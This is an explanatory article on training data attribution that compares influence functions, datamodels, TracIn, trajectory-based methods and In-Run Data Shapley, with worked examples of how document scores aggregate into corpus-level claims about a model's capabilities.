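# Estimating which training corpora drove a model's capabilities: TracIn, TRAK and group-level data attribution

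## What it means to say that a corpus drove a capability

Training data attribution estimates how much each part of a training set contributed to the trained model's behaviour. A part may be a single document or a corpus segment, which is a named portion of the data, such as a source, topic, format or language, that researchers score as one unit. Developers use these estimates to find faulty data and to choose what to train on next, and some researchers hope to base payments to data owners on them. The field grew out of robust statistics, and its early practitioners wanted to know how far one outlier could shift a fitted regression line (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*).

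Two widely used methods for neural networks, TracIn and TRAK, calculate an influence score for each training document without retraining the model. The score is an estimate, so researchers need to define what it estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent work that they should do this before judging how well a method estimates it. This takes some care for a corpus and a capability, because asking whether one "drove" the other can mean several questions with different answers.

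### How data gets into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, uses an enormous quantity of text to adjust the parameters so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

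The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, together with the rate of that increase. Training by gradient descent moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, averaged over a batch of documents, then repeats with the next batch. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

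A training document affects a model trained by gradient descent only through its gradient at the steps where it appears in the batch. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, every gradient-based method builds on this idea, and it should therefore be possible to work out a document's influence by examining the right gradients.

In attribution, a capability is defined as a model's loss or accuracy on a stated benchmark. The query gradient is the gradient of the loss on the benchmark items. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a benchmark samples one facet of a capability, and that a model scoring near chance provides little signal for attribution.

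### Shaping a model and supporting an answer

"Attribution" has two meanings in work on language models, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution is the search for sources that support a model's output. If a chatbot states the year in which a bridge opened, an encyclopedia article that gives the same year supports the statement, whether or not the model trained on that article. Contributive attribution is the study of which training data shaped the model, and the claim that a corpus drove a capability is of this kind.

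The text that supports a model's answer can differ sharply from the text that contributed to it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to use influence scores to find the documents behind a model's factual answers. In one, by Ruis and colleagues, documents that supported the fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55% of cases. In another, by Chang and colleagues, an influence method did worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at retrieving text that states the fact. These are poor results for retrieval, but they are harder to interpret as contributive attribution, because an answer may depend partly on documents that never state the fact, such as ones that teach which kinds of name go with which kinds of question. A low hit rate alone doesn't show whether the scores are wrong or have correctly identified an unexpected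 source.

### Remove, reweight or replace

Within contributive attribution, Matlin and colleagues distinguish three changes to the data, each with its own formula. In these formulas, f is the benchmark score of a trained model.

- Removal compares a model trained on everything with a model trained on everything except the segment. The difference in f, averaged over the randomness of training, is the leave-group-out effect.
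- Reweighting multiplies the segment's weight in the training loss by 1 + ε, where ε is tiny, and takes the rate at which f changes with ε. The result is a slope at the present mixture.
- Replacement moves from one mixture of segments to another. The effect is f under the new mixture minus f under the old one.

The true effect of a segment is the change in f after retraining the model with one of these changes. A score that estimates one of these effects may be a poor guide to the others. For example, if code makes up a third of the training tokens, removing all of it could ruin the model's programming ability, while increasing its weight by one per cent might have almost no effect. Replacing it with an equally large collection of similar code from another site might not change f at all, even though the original collection taught the model everything it knew about programming.

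Pretraining usually has a fixed token budget, so a developer who drops a corpus has to replace it with other data, and the result depends on which data they choose. If nothing replaces the corpus, the comparison mixes the effect of losing that data with the effect of a shorter training run. A claim that a corpus is worth four points of accuracy is therefore incomplete without a statement of what, if anything, replaced it.

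Matlin and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of action made a great difference. Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to trace toxic output in a small language model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. When the researchers instead scored individual tokens and penalised the small toxic clusters during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. This method changed both the unit of scoring and the action, so the case does not isolate the effect of the action. It does show that a document's high score is weak evidence that deleting it will help.

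The value of a corpus also changes during training. Data that built a capability early on may no longer help, and data that contributed little so far may become useful once the model has learned its prerequisites. The corpus that drove a capability is therefore not necessarily the one to buy more of. For this reason, Matlin and colleagues define the value of a data change relative to a checkpoint, a mixture and a remaining budget.

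### Three corpora that overlap

Removal has its own difficulty, which an invented example shows. Three corpora, A, B and C, are available for training. An untrained model scores 0 on some benchmark, and training on each combination gives the following scores.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 3 |
| A and B | 7 |
| A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 9 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

We can measure each corpus's effect by leaving it out of the full set while keeping the other two. Removing A lowers the score from 10 to 9, so A is worth 1. Removing B also lowers it to 9, and removing C lowers it to 7, so B is worth 1 and C is worth 3. These effects sum to 5, which leaves half of the model's 10 points unassigned. C's effect is also much larger than A's or B's, although C is the weakest of the three on its own.

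The cause is the overlap between A and B. Either one alone adds 6 points, but the two together add only 7, so most of what A teaches is also in B. Removing just one of them lowers the score by 1 point, and adding the two separate losses would predict a loss of 2 for removing both. Removing both actually lowers the score from 10 to 3, a loss of 7. Additivity, the assumption that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, therefore fails here.

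The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles overlap by adding the corpora to the training set one at a time, crediting each with the gain it brings, and averaging that credit over all possible orders. Three corpora can be added in six orders. A brings 6 points in the three orders where it comes before B and 1 point in the three where it comes after B, so its average is 3.5. B also gets 3.5, by symmetry. C adds 3 points in every order, so it gets 3.

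| Corpus | Score alone | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The Shapley values add up to all 10 points, as they always do when the untrained score is zero. They also have three other properties, which Hammoudeh and Lowd set out as axioms. Data that never changes the score gets no credit, two pieces of data that always add the same amount get equal credit, and when the scores on two benchmarks are combined, the values combine in the same way. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but a corpus's Shapley value doesn't predict how much the score would fall without that corpus. A has a value of 3.5, but dropping it lowers the score by 1 point.

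The Shapley interaction index measures the overlap directly. For a pair, it is the gain from adding both minus the gains from adding each separately, averaged over the other data that may be present. For A and B, it is 7 − 6 − 6 = −5 whether or not C is present. It is zero for A and C and for B and C.

Real training data seems to contain a good deal of this kind of overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues describe how Misra and Mahowald (2024) filtered every instance of one unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", out of a training corpus. Models trained on the filtered corpus still handled the construction, apparently because they had learned enough from related ones. A leave-group-out test would attribute little of this ability to the removed sentences, though they may well have supported it in the original model. However, Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words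 into training text and found that models learned the words' grammar from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

### The influence function

Removal and the Shapley value both require retraining. The classical way around it is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from statistics into deep learning. For a training document z and a query q, with n documents in the training set, the estimated effect of z is

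influence(z, q) = (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The symbol ∇L(q) stands for the query gradient, ∇L(z) for the gradient of the loss on the training document, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. With this sign, a positive score means that the document helped. (Koh and Liang print the expression with a minus sign and without the factor 1/n, because they report how the query loss changes when the document's weight goes up.)

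The rightmost factor, the training gradient, describes which way the document pushed the parameters and how hard. A document that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a small gradient, so it has little influence. The query gradient describes which parameter changes affect the benchmark. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on the document also lowers the loss on the query.

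The inverse Hessian adjusts the score for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as a measure of the other training points' "resistance". Suppose a model has two parameters, and both gradients equal 1 in each. Without the Hessian, each parameter contributes 1 to the score. If the training loss curves steeply along the first parameter, with a curvature of 10, and gently along the second, with a curvature of 0.1, dividing by the curvature makes the contributions 0.1 and 10. Removing one document would barely move the first parameter, because many others constrain it, but could move the second a long way, because few others do.

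The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss and that the loss surface is shaped like a single bowl. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple model that meets these conditions, a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, and its predictions closely matched the results of actual leave-one-out retraining. Neural networks do not meet the conditions, and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separates the resulting error into five components.

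On every task Bae and colleagues tried, including language modelling, three of the five components accounted for most of the gap between influence estimates and retraining from scratch. The largest conceptual difference is the starting point. An influence function describes the neighbourhood of the finished model, so it resembles a warm start, in which training resumes from the finished parameters without the document. Retraining from scratch may settle in a different minimum. The other two large components are a damping term, which practitioners add to make H invertible and which ties the answer to the existing parameters, and stopping training before it reaches a minimum, as usually happens. Errors in the calculation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the influence function accurately estimates how the model would change if it lost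 the document while keeping its predictions close to what they were, which is different from the effect of retraining.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a similar but somewhat narrower conclusion. Its analysis and experiments support using influence functions to predict the effect of briefly fine-tuning on the changed data, though the predictions become less accurate as training continues. Both results suggest that the method comes close to answering the reweighting question. What a model would be like if a corpus had never been in its pretraining data is a cold-start question, and answering it requires evidence beyond influence functions.

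### Datamodels, the expensive standard

A different approach is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the training set. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) records each retrained model's output on one chosen test example, then fits a regression that assigns a weight to every training example. The sum of the weights of the examples in a subset, plus a constant, predicts the output of a model trained on that subset. The fitted function is the datamodel, and its weights serve as influence scores.

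The main testbed was CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the images, the predictions for new random subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the true average outputs. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen by their weights (0.4% of the set) was enough to make the networks misclassify the image.

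A plain sum does surprisingly well, but the three-corpus table shows where it can still go wrong. Fitting a datamodel to all eight combinations, including the empty one, gives weights of 3.5, 3.5 and 3 and a constant of 1.25. Every prediction is off by exactly 1.25 points, which is tolerable as an average error. But the fitted weights imply that dropping A from the full set loses 3.5 points, when the actual loss is 1. A datamodel describes the kind of subset it was fitted on, and a random subset would very rarely leave out an entire corpus.

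Datamodels are nonetheless the field's closest thing to a reference method. *TRAK* (2023), the paper that introduced the estimator of that name, calls them the "oracle" and identifies retraining as their bottleneck. Researchers can also use the retrained models to evaluate methods that need less compute, through a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million networks across two image datasets and several subset sizes, which was feasible because one CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on a single graphics processor.

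### What retraining costs, and why groups make better units

Pretraining a language model is slow, and measuring the removal effect of each of n documents requires n + 1 models, one for each omission and one trained on everything. Grouping the documents into k segments reduces this to k + 1 (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024, *Generalized Group Data Attribution*). WebOrganizer (Wettig and colleagues, 2025) sorts web text by 24 topics and 24 formats, producing 576 segments, which Matlin and colleagues use in a sample protocol for testing attribution. Leaving out each segment once would still take 577 pretraining runs. Exact Shapley values would in principle require a model for every combination of segments, a number with 174 digits.

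Even 577 runs would not be enough, because two runs on identical data produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, trace the differences to the random starting parameters and the random batches. They argue that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data, since some examples change the spread of the results without changing the average. Estimating only the average still requires repeating each run. Training each condition five times would take 2,885 runs. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

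Direct tests are possible when the models are small and there are few segments. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of several grammatical phenomena, they trained one model with the relevant sentences and one without, then checked whether the influence scores identified those sentences. For a commercial-scale model and hundreds of segments, only approximation is practical. The exact influence function is impractical too, because it requires the Hessian, which has a billion times a billion entries for a model with a billion parameters. Usable methods have to simplify that matrix or do without it.

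The randomness of training also affects the choice of unit. Ley and colleagues argue that removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change the parameters or outputs by a statistically detectable amount. Some learning algorithms guarantee such stability, as differential privacy does by limiting how much any one record can alter the result. For these algorithms, the leave-one-out effect of a document may be too small to be meaningful, however many times training is repeated. Redundancy also reduces the effect of removing a web page, because the page usually has many near-copies from which the model would learn the same thing.

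Removing an entire segment takes out much of this redundancy at once and can produce a change large enough to distinguish from noise. Developers also add, drop and buy data in segments. Matlin and colleagues advise matching the unit of attribution to the unit someone intends to change, and warn that a broad segment can hide opposing effects. If half of its documents help a capability and the other half harm it, the segment as a whole may appear to have no effect.

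## TracIn: adding up loss reductions along the training run

TracIn does without the Hessian. An influence function examines only the finished model, whereas TracIn goes back over the training run and adds up how far the query loss fell at the steps that used a given document. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers the difference between a function's values at two points by adding up its small changes along the path between them. (Later papers usually cite this work under its lead author's surname, Pruthi.)

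### From loss changes to gradients

The definition starts from an idealised run that trains on one document per step. Let wₜ be the parameters before step t, and L(q; wₜ) the query loss at that point. A document's score is the total reduction in query loss over the steps that used it:

ideal score(z, q) = Σ [L(q; wₜ) − L(q; wₜ₊₁)], summed over the steps t that use z

Garima and colleagues call documents with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

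The documents' scores add up to exactly the fall in query loss between the start and end of training. Suppose the loss goes from 4.0 to 3.1, then up to 3.3, then down to 2.5. The three steps contribute scores of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.8, which sum to 1.5, the same as 4.0 − 2.5. Each intermediate loss cancels because it appears twice, at the end of one step and at the start of the next. This lemma requires only that each step use a single document, so it holds for any optimiser and any step size.

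The idealised score is impractical, because someone would have to choose the query before training and measure its loss at every step. Garima and colleagues therefore replace the measured change with an estimate from the gradient. Over a short step, the query loss changes by roughly the query gradient times the movement of the parameters. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by −ηₜ × ∇L(z; wₜ), where ηₜ is the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step. Putting the two together gives

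L(q; wₜ) − L(q; wₜ₊₁) ≈ ηₜ × ∇L(q; wₜ) · ∇L(z; wₜ)

The approximation assumes plain gradient descent and steps so short that the slope of the query loss barely changes within each one. The error in a single step shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts it to about a quarter. With this approximation, the scores add up only approximately to the total fall in loss.

Real training averages the gradients of a batch of b documents at each step. There is no obvious way to divide the exact loss change among them, because the effect of one document depends on which others moved the parameters at the same time. The first-order estimate is easy to divide, since it is already a sum with one term per document. Each document receives its own term:

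TracIn(z, q) = Σ (ηₜ / b) × ∇L(q; wₜ) · ∇L(z; wₜ), summed over the steps t whose batch contains z

The price is the assumption that documents in the same batch do not interact.

This formula still requires the parameters from every step, and developers save only a few checkpoints. The practical version, which Garima and colleagues call TracInCP, sums over k saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ × ∇L(q; wᵢ) · ∇L(z; wᵢ), summed over checkpoints i = 1 to k

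This approximation assumes that training visits every document exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, that the learning rate stays constant in between, and that a document's gradient at the next checkpoint resembles its gradient when training used it. It also drops the factor 1/b, but this does not change the ranking when the batch size is fixed.

Garima and colleagues describe this version as a heuristic, but they see an advantage in ignoring the order in which a particular run visited the documents, because that order would be different in another run. They also interpret the formula as an estimate of what a document would have contributed if training had visited it at each checkpoint. On that reading, a developer can score documents that the model never trained on, although such a score does not measure a contribution to the existing model.

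### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters and its training data has three segments: code, books and web pages. To keep the arithmetic short, each segment has a single mean gradient at each of two checkpoints. (How document scores should combine into a corpus score is the subject of the next section.)

| | Checkpoint 1 (learning rate 0.1) | Checkpoint 2 (learning rate 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
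| Query gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) |
| Code | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Books | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Web | (0, −1) | (0, −0.2) |

For books, the dot product at checkpoint 1 is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and multiplying by the learning rate gives 0.3. At checkpoint 2, the dot product is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and multiplying by that checkpoint's learning rate gives 0.0375. The same calculation for the other segments gives these scores.

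| Segment | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Books | 0.3 | 0.0375 | 0.3375 |
| Web | −0.2 | −0.005 | −0.205 |

Code has the longest gradient at checkpoint 1, but that gradient affects only the first parameter, and the query loss is twice as sensitive to the second. The books gradient affects both parameters, and books get the highest score. The web gradient points against the query gradient, so a step that lowers the loss on web pages raises it on the query. The three scores sum to 0.3825, the predicted fall in query loss if training took one step on each mean gradient at each checkpoint.

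The ranking depends on which checkpoints the developer kept. Code scores higher than books at checkpoint 2, so someone who had saved only that last checkpoint would conclude that code mattered most. Checkpoint 1 contributes most to the totals because its gradients are larger and its learning rate is higher.

### The original tests

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly as a way to detect wrong labels. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 after changing the labels of 10% of the training images, each to the wrong class that an earlier model had scored highest. They ranked the images by self-influence, the score of an image with itself as the query. TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and a third method, representer points, placed less than 50% in the first 20% of theirs. Correcting the labels that TracIn found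 also raised test accuracy more than correcting those the other two methods found.

Self-influence is the score an item gets when it is both the document and the query. The dot product is then the squared length of a single gradient, so the ranking sorts images by gradient size. A mislabelled image has a large gradient because the model keeps predicting something other than its given label. The test therefore shows that TracIn can find outliers. It contains no separate benchmark, and it does not measure whether the direction of one item's gradient predicts its effect on another item. Any claim that a corpus drove a capability depends on that prediction.

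A second test checked the first-order approximation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For 100 test images, Garima and colleagues compared the loss change predicted from the gradients at each training step with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that dot products can replace measured loss changes, at least in a network with 240,000 parameters. But the test covered only the effect of a whole batch on the next set of parameters. They did not remove any data and retrain, so the result cannot show how the finished model would have differed without a given group of images.

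The same experiments showed that the choice of checkpoints affects the scores. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images that TracIn caught also varied by checkpoint, with more deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th. Garima and colleagues attribute this to the model learning different classes at different times.

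### Where language models break the assumptions

Developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, and rarely with plain gradient descent. For every parameter, both optimisers keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and another of the squares of those gradients. They move each parameter along the momentum and divide the movement by the square root of the second average, so parameters that usually receive large gradients take proportionally smaller steps.

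This can reverse a ranking. Suppose recent gradients in the worked example have typically had size 0.5 in the first parameter and 2 in the second. Even without momentum, dividing each parameter's step by these sizes changes the scores at checkpoint 1 from 0.2 to 0.4 for code and from −0.2 to −0.1 for web, while books stay at 0.3, so code now ranks first. With momentum, a document's gradient also keeps moving the parameters for several steps after its batch, but TracIn assigns all of the movement at those steps to other documents. Garima and colleagues noted that the first-order formula should change with the optimiser, but expected the checkpoint version to keep its form.

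Checkpoints are also a worse fit for pretraining than for image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network passed over its data 270 times, so each image appeared between any two checkpoints. Pretraining may use a document only once, with checkpoints thousands of steps apart. TracInCP then counts the document at every checkpoint, though training was using other data at those points, and may have no checkpoint near the one step that used the document. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very start, when the loss fluctuates, and from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. They also warn that relying on the final model alone could make the results noisy.

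Another problem is that a few documents with very large gradients can top the list for unrelated queries. A dot product multiplies the two gradients' lengths by the cosine of the angle between them, so a garbled page with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.05 scores as high as a relevant page with a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.5. Garima and colleagues saw this in a text classifier trained on encyclopedia entries, where misclassified training examples were strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples. They filtered these examples out to see a clearer pattern. Dividing each gradient by its length would reduce the effect, but the scores would then no longer add up to the fall in loss.

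### Early updates change later ones

TracIn scores a document by the loss changes at the training steps that used it. It doesn't account for how removing the document would change the parameters at every later step. The resulting error can be large even when the loss changes are computed exactly and the model is trained with plain gradient descent.

A simple example is a model with a single parameter w that starts at 0, and a query loss of (1 − w)² / 2, which is lowest at w = 1. Documents A and B are identical, and each has the same loss as the query. Training takes one step on A and then one on B, with a learning rate of 0.5. The step on A moves w to 0.5 and lowers the query loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The step on B moves w to 0.75 and lowers the query loss to 0.031.

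| Document | Idealised TracIn score | Rise in final loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| B | 0.094 | 0.094 |

A gets four times as much credit as B only because it came first. Removing either one has the same effect, since the remaining document takes the model to 0.5 and the loss ends at 0.125. Without A, B would have made the larger reduction, so most of A's contribution was replaceable.

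Garima and colleagues consider the removal question inferior in cases like this, because near copies mask each other's influence. That is a reasonable argument for using TracIn to divide credit. In the example, its scores sum to the whole fall in loss of 0.469, whereas the two removal effects sum to only 0.188. The argument does not justify using TracIn to predict what happens when a developer drops the data. TracIn also gives identical documents unequal credit, which is awkward even when the aim is only to divide credit.

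A related method called SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, aims at the removal effect instead. It follows a document's push on the parameters through all the later steps:

SGD-influence(z, q) = ηₛ × ∇L(q; w_T)ᵀ × Π (I − ηₜHₜ) × ∇L(z; wₛ)

Here s is the step that used the document, w_T the final parameters, Hₜ the Hessian of the batch loss at step t, and I the identity matrix. The product runs over the steps after s. Where the loss curves upward, each factor shrinks the push because later training partly corrects it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, for example, the push shrinks by a fifth per step and loses nearly 90% of its size after ten steps. Where the curvature is negative, the push grows. In the two-document example, the formula gives A and B scores of 0.0625 each. Both scores are a third too low because the steps are large, but they are correctly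 equal.

### Measuring the error of trajectory methods

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the estimates from methods of this family differ from the results of retraining. It mainly studied an efficient implementation of SGD-influence from *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), so its results apply only indirectly to TracIn. TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent, and it ignores how later training steps change an update's effect, so there is little reason to expect it to be more accurate.

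The error is of three kinds. Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used, such as one with a different optimiser. Algorithm error comes from approximations such as treating changes as linear. System error, which was small, comes from rounding and the slight unpredictability of graphics processors.

The main configuration error was assuming a different optimiser from the one used in training. To correct it, Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, which tracks how a document's effect carries through the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages. They tested the scores by omitting one example from one training step, replaying the rest of the run and recording the change in final loss. For the language models, they repeated this with 50 examples in each setting, then calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual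 effects.

| Model and training | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining on WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction roughly doubled the correlation in most of these cases. A reverse check also supports the explanation that a method does well when it assumes the optimiser the run used. When Deng and colleagues trained small image networks with plain gradient descent, SGD-influence scored higher in every configuration, in one case 0.71 against 0.05.

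Most of the remaining error was algorithm error, which grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the document's use and the end of training. The second factor is a problem for pretraining, which takes far more steps than these runs of fewer than 100. On GPT-2 at the higher learning rate, doubling the training text from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens, with text blocks of the same length, cut the correlation of AdamW-influence from 0.67 to 0.33. At the lower learning rate, the same change made little difference (0.81 against 0.79), so longer training harms the estimates most when the steps are large.

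AdamW-influence takes about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence. It also can't use random projection, the usual way of compressing gradients, because a projection mixes parameters that AdamW rescales individually. Deng and colleagues instead kept a random subset of the parameters and averaged the results over ten subsets. They also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On small image networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the real error, so a user could at least identify the least reliable scores.

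Their other remedy is to predict effects over fewer steps. At each training step, a selection algorithm scores a batch of candidate documents by their predicted effect K steps later and trains on the best ones. A larger K captures more of a document's consequences but accumulates more error. On MNIST the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. TracIn appears in one comparison, in which each method chose half of the candidate examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B. The fine-tuned models were compared by perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on a question-answering test. Selection by TracIn after a complete training pass gave 2.15, AdamW-influence used in the same way gave 1.96, and AdamW-influence with a short horizon during training gave 1.89. The gap between the first two figures reflects the combined effect of using the right optimiser and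 following later steps.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) also found this limit on longer runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, they trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. They used MAGIC, which differentiates the query loss back through every optimiser update and so accounts for the actual optimiser and all later steps. Over the 86-million-parameter model's full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but their linear datamodeling score was only about 0.2, close to chance.

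Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues restarted the 152-million-parameter model from four checkpoints, trained it for 100 more steps each time, and scored only the data in those steps. The scores predicted the results of retraining with a correlation of 0.86 or more in every window. On the same tests, the correlation was near zero for a shortcut that tempts many users, the plain dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint (TracInCP with k = 1). More checkpoints might have helped, and the comparison does not show how much of the failure was due to the optimiser.

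The accurate scores still applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in a run with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the original. Patterns across whole families of data, such as worked examples or code traces, did recur. That favours groups as the unit of attribution, though the recurring pattern was often a mix of large positive and large negative scores that averaged close to zero.

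### In-Run Data Shapley

Another way to avoid gaps between checkpoints is to calculate the scores during training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which does this at every step. It treats each step as a cooperative game whose players are the documents in the batch and whose payoff is the change in query loss. A document's final score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

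Wang and colleagues avoid trying every subset of every batch by approximating the loss change, which gives a formula with two terms. With positive scores for helpful documents, the credit at one step is

ηₜ × ∇L(q) · ∇L(z) − (ηₜ² / 2) × ∇L(z)ᵀ × H_q × G

where H_q is the Hessian of the query loss, G is the sum of the gradients in the batch, and the learning rate already includes the division by batch size. The first term is the TracIn dot product. TracIn is therefore a Shapley value too, for a game in which the gains simply add up. The second term accounts for interactions within the batch and usually lowers the score of a document whose batch contains near copies.

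If A and B are in the same batch in the one-parameter model, each with an effective learning rate of 0.25, together they move w from 0 to 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.375. The first-order term gives each document 0.25, for a total of 0.5, which is more than the actual fall. The second-order term corrects this by subtracting 0.0625 from each, leaving 0.1875 each and a total of exactly 0.375. The copies now also receive equal credit. If they were in different batches, the earlier one would again receive more, because each step's game starts from the parameters that the real run had reached.

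Scoring every step is difficult because computing a separate gradient for each document takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues found a way to get the dot products without forming the gradients. In a simple layer of a network, a document's gradient is a grid of numbers, each the product of one entry from the layer's input and one entry from an error signal that training calculates anyway. The dot product of two such grids equals the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this replaces a dot product over 2.4 million numbers with one over 768 and another over 3,072. For text, these products are summed over pairs of tokens. With this method, first-order scoring took almost no longer than ordinary training, and second-order scoring took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than a direct implementation.

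Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, which they trained on the non-copyrighted parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. They used a passage of mathematics as the query and added up the second-order scores by source over the first 10,000 steps. Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, received a far larger share of the credit than their share of the data. The score for general web pages was positive for the first few steps, then negative, then close to zero. Wang and colleagues infer that general text teaches basic grammar and common knowledge early on, and that specialised sources contribute more later. This is plausible, but it rests on a single query, and they did not retrain the model without arXiv or without the web pages to check whether its performance on mathematics fell as the scores would suggest.

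They did retrain after a different intervention, which was to remove the roughly 16% of training texts with negative second-order scores against the Pile's general validation set. The new model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. First-order scores gave about the same saving in half the running time, so the interaction term added little there. Influence functions did slightly worse. The result supports using the scores to find bad documents, much as TracIn found bad labels, but it is weaker evidence about how to rank large, useful sources.

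In-Run Data Shapley inherits some of TracIn's weaknesses. Its fast calculation works only for plain gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues used that as a stand-in for Adam. Deng and colleagues later found that the same mismatch badly hurt SGD-influence. In-Run Data Shapley also needs the query before training starts, which rules out benchmarks written after training. For those, Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them. This brings back the gaps they criticise in TracInCP, whose results, they note, depend heavily on which checkpoints the user selects.

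## From document scores to corpus scores

TracIn and TRAK score individual documents. To turn these scores into a claim about a corpus and a capability, a researcher has to decide which documents to group together, which gradient represents the benchmark, and whether to sum or average the scores. Each choice can change which corpus ranks highest.

### Drawing the segments

A web page has a source, a topic, a format and a language, so a corpus can be divided into segments by any of these. If each division puts every document in exactly one segment, the segment scores add up to the same total under every division. The conclusions may still differ, as these invented scores illustrate.

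| Summed score | English | Polish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum pages | 30 | −25 | 5 |
| Encyclopedia pages | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Both sources | 35 | −5 | 30 |

A developer who segments only by language would drop all the Polish text, losing the useful encyclopedia pages along with the harmful forum pages. Segmenting only by source would give them no reason to drop anything. A developer has to segment by both to see that the Polish part of the forum is the best candidate for removal. But if a licence covers the whole forum, the forum's total is the relevant figure, because the buyer has to accept or reject the forum as a whole.

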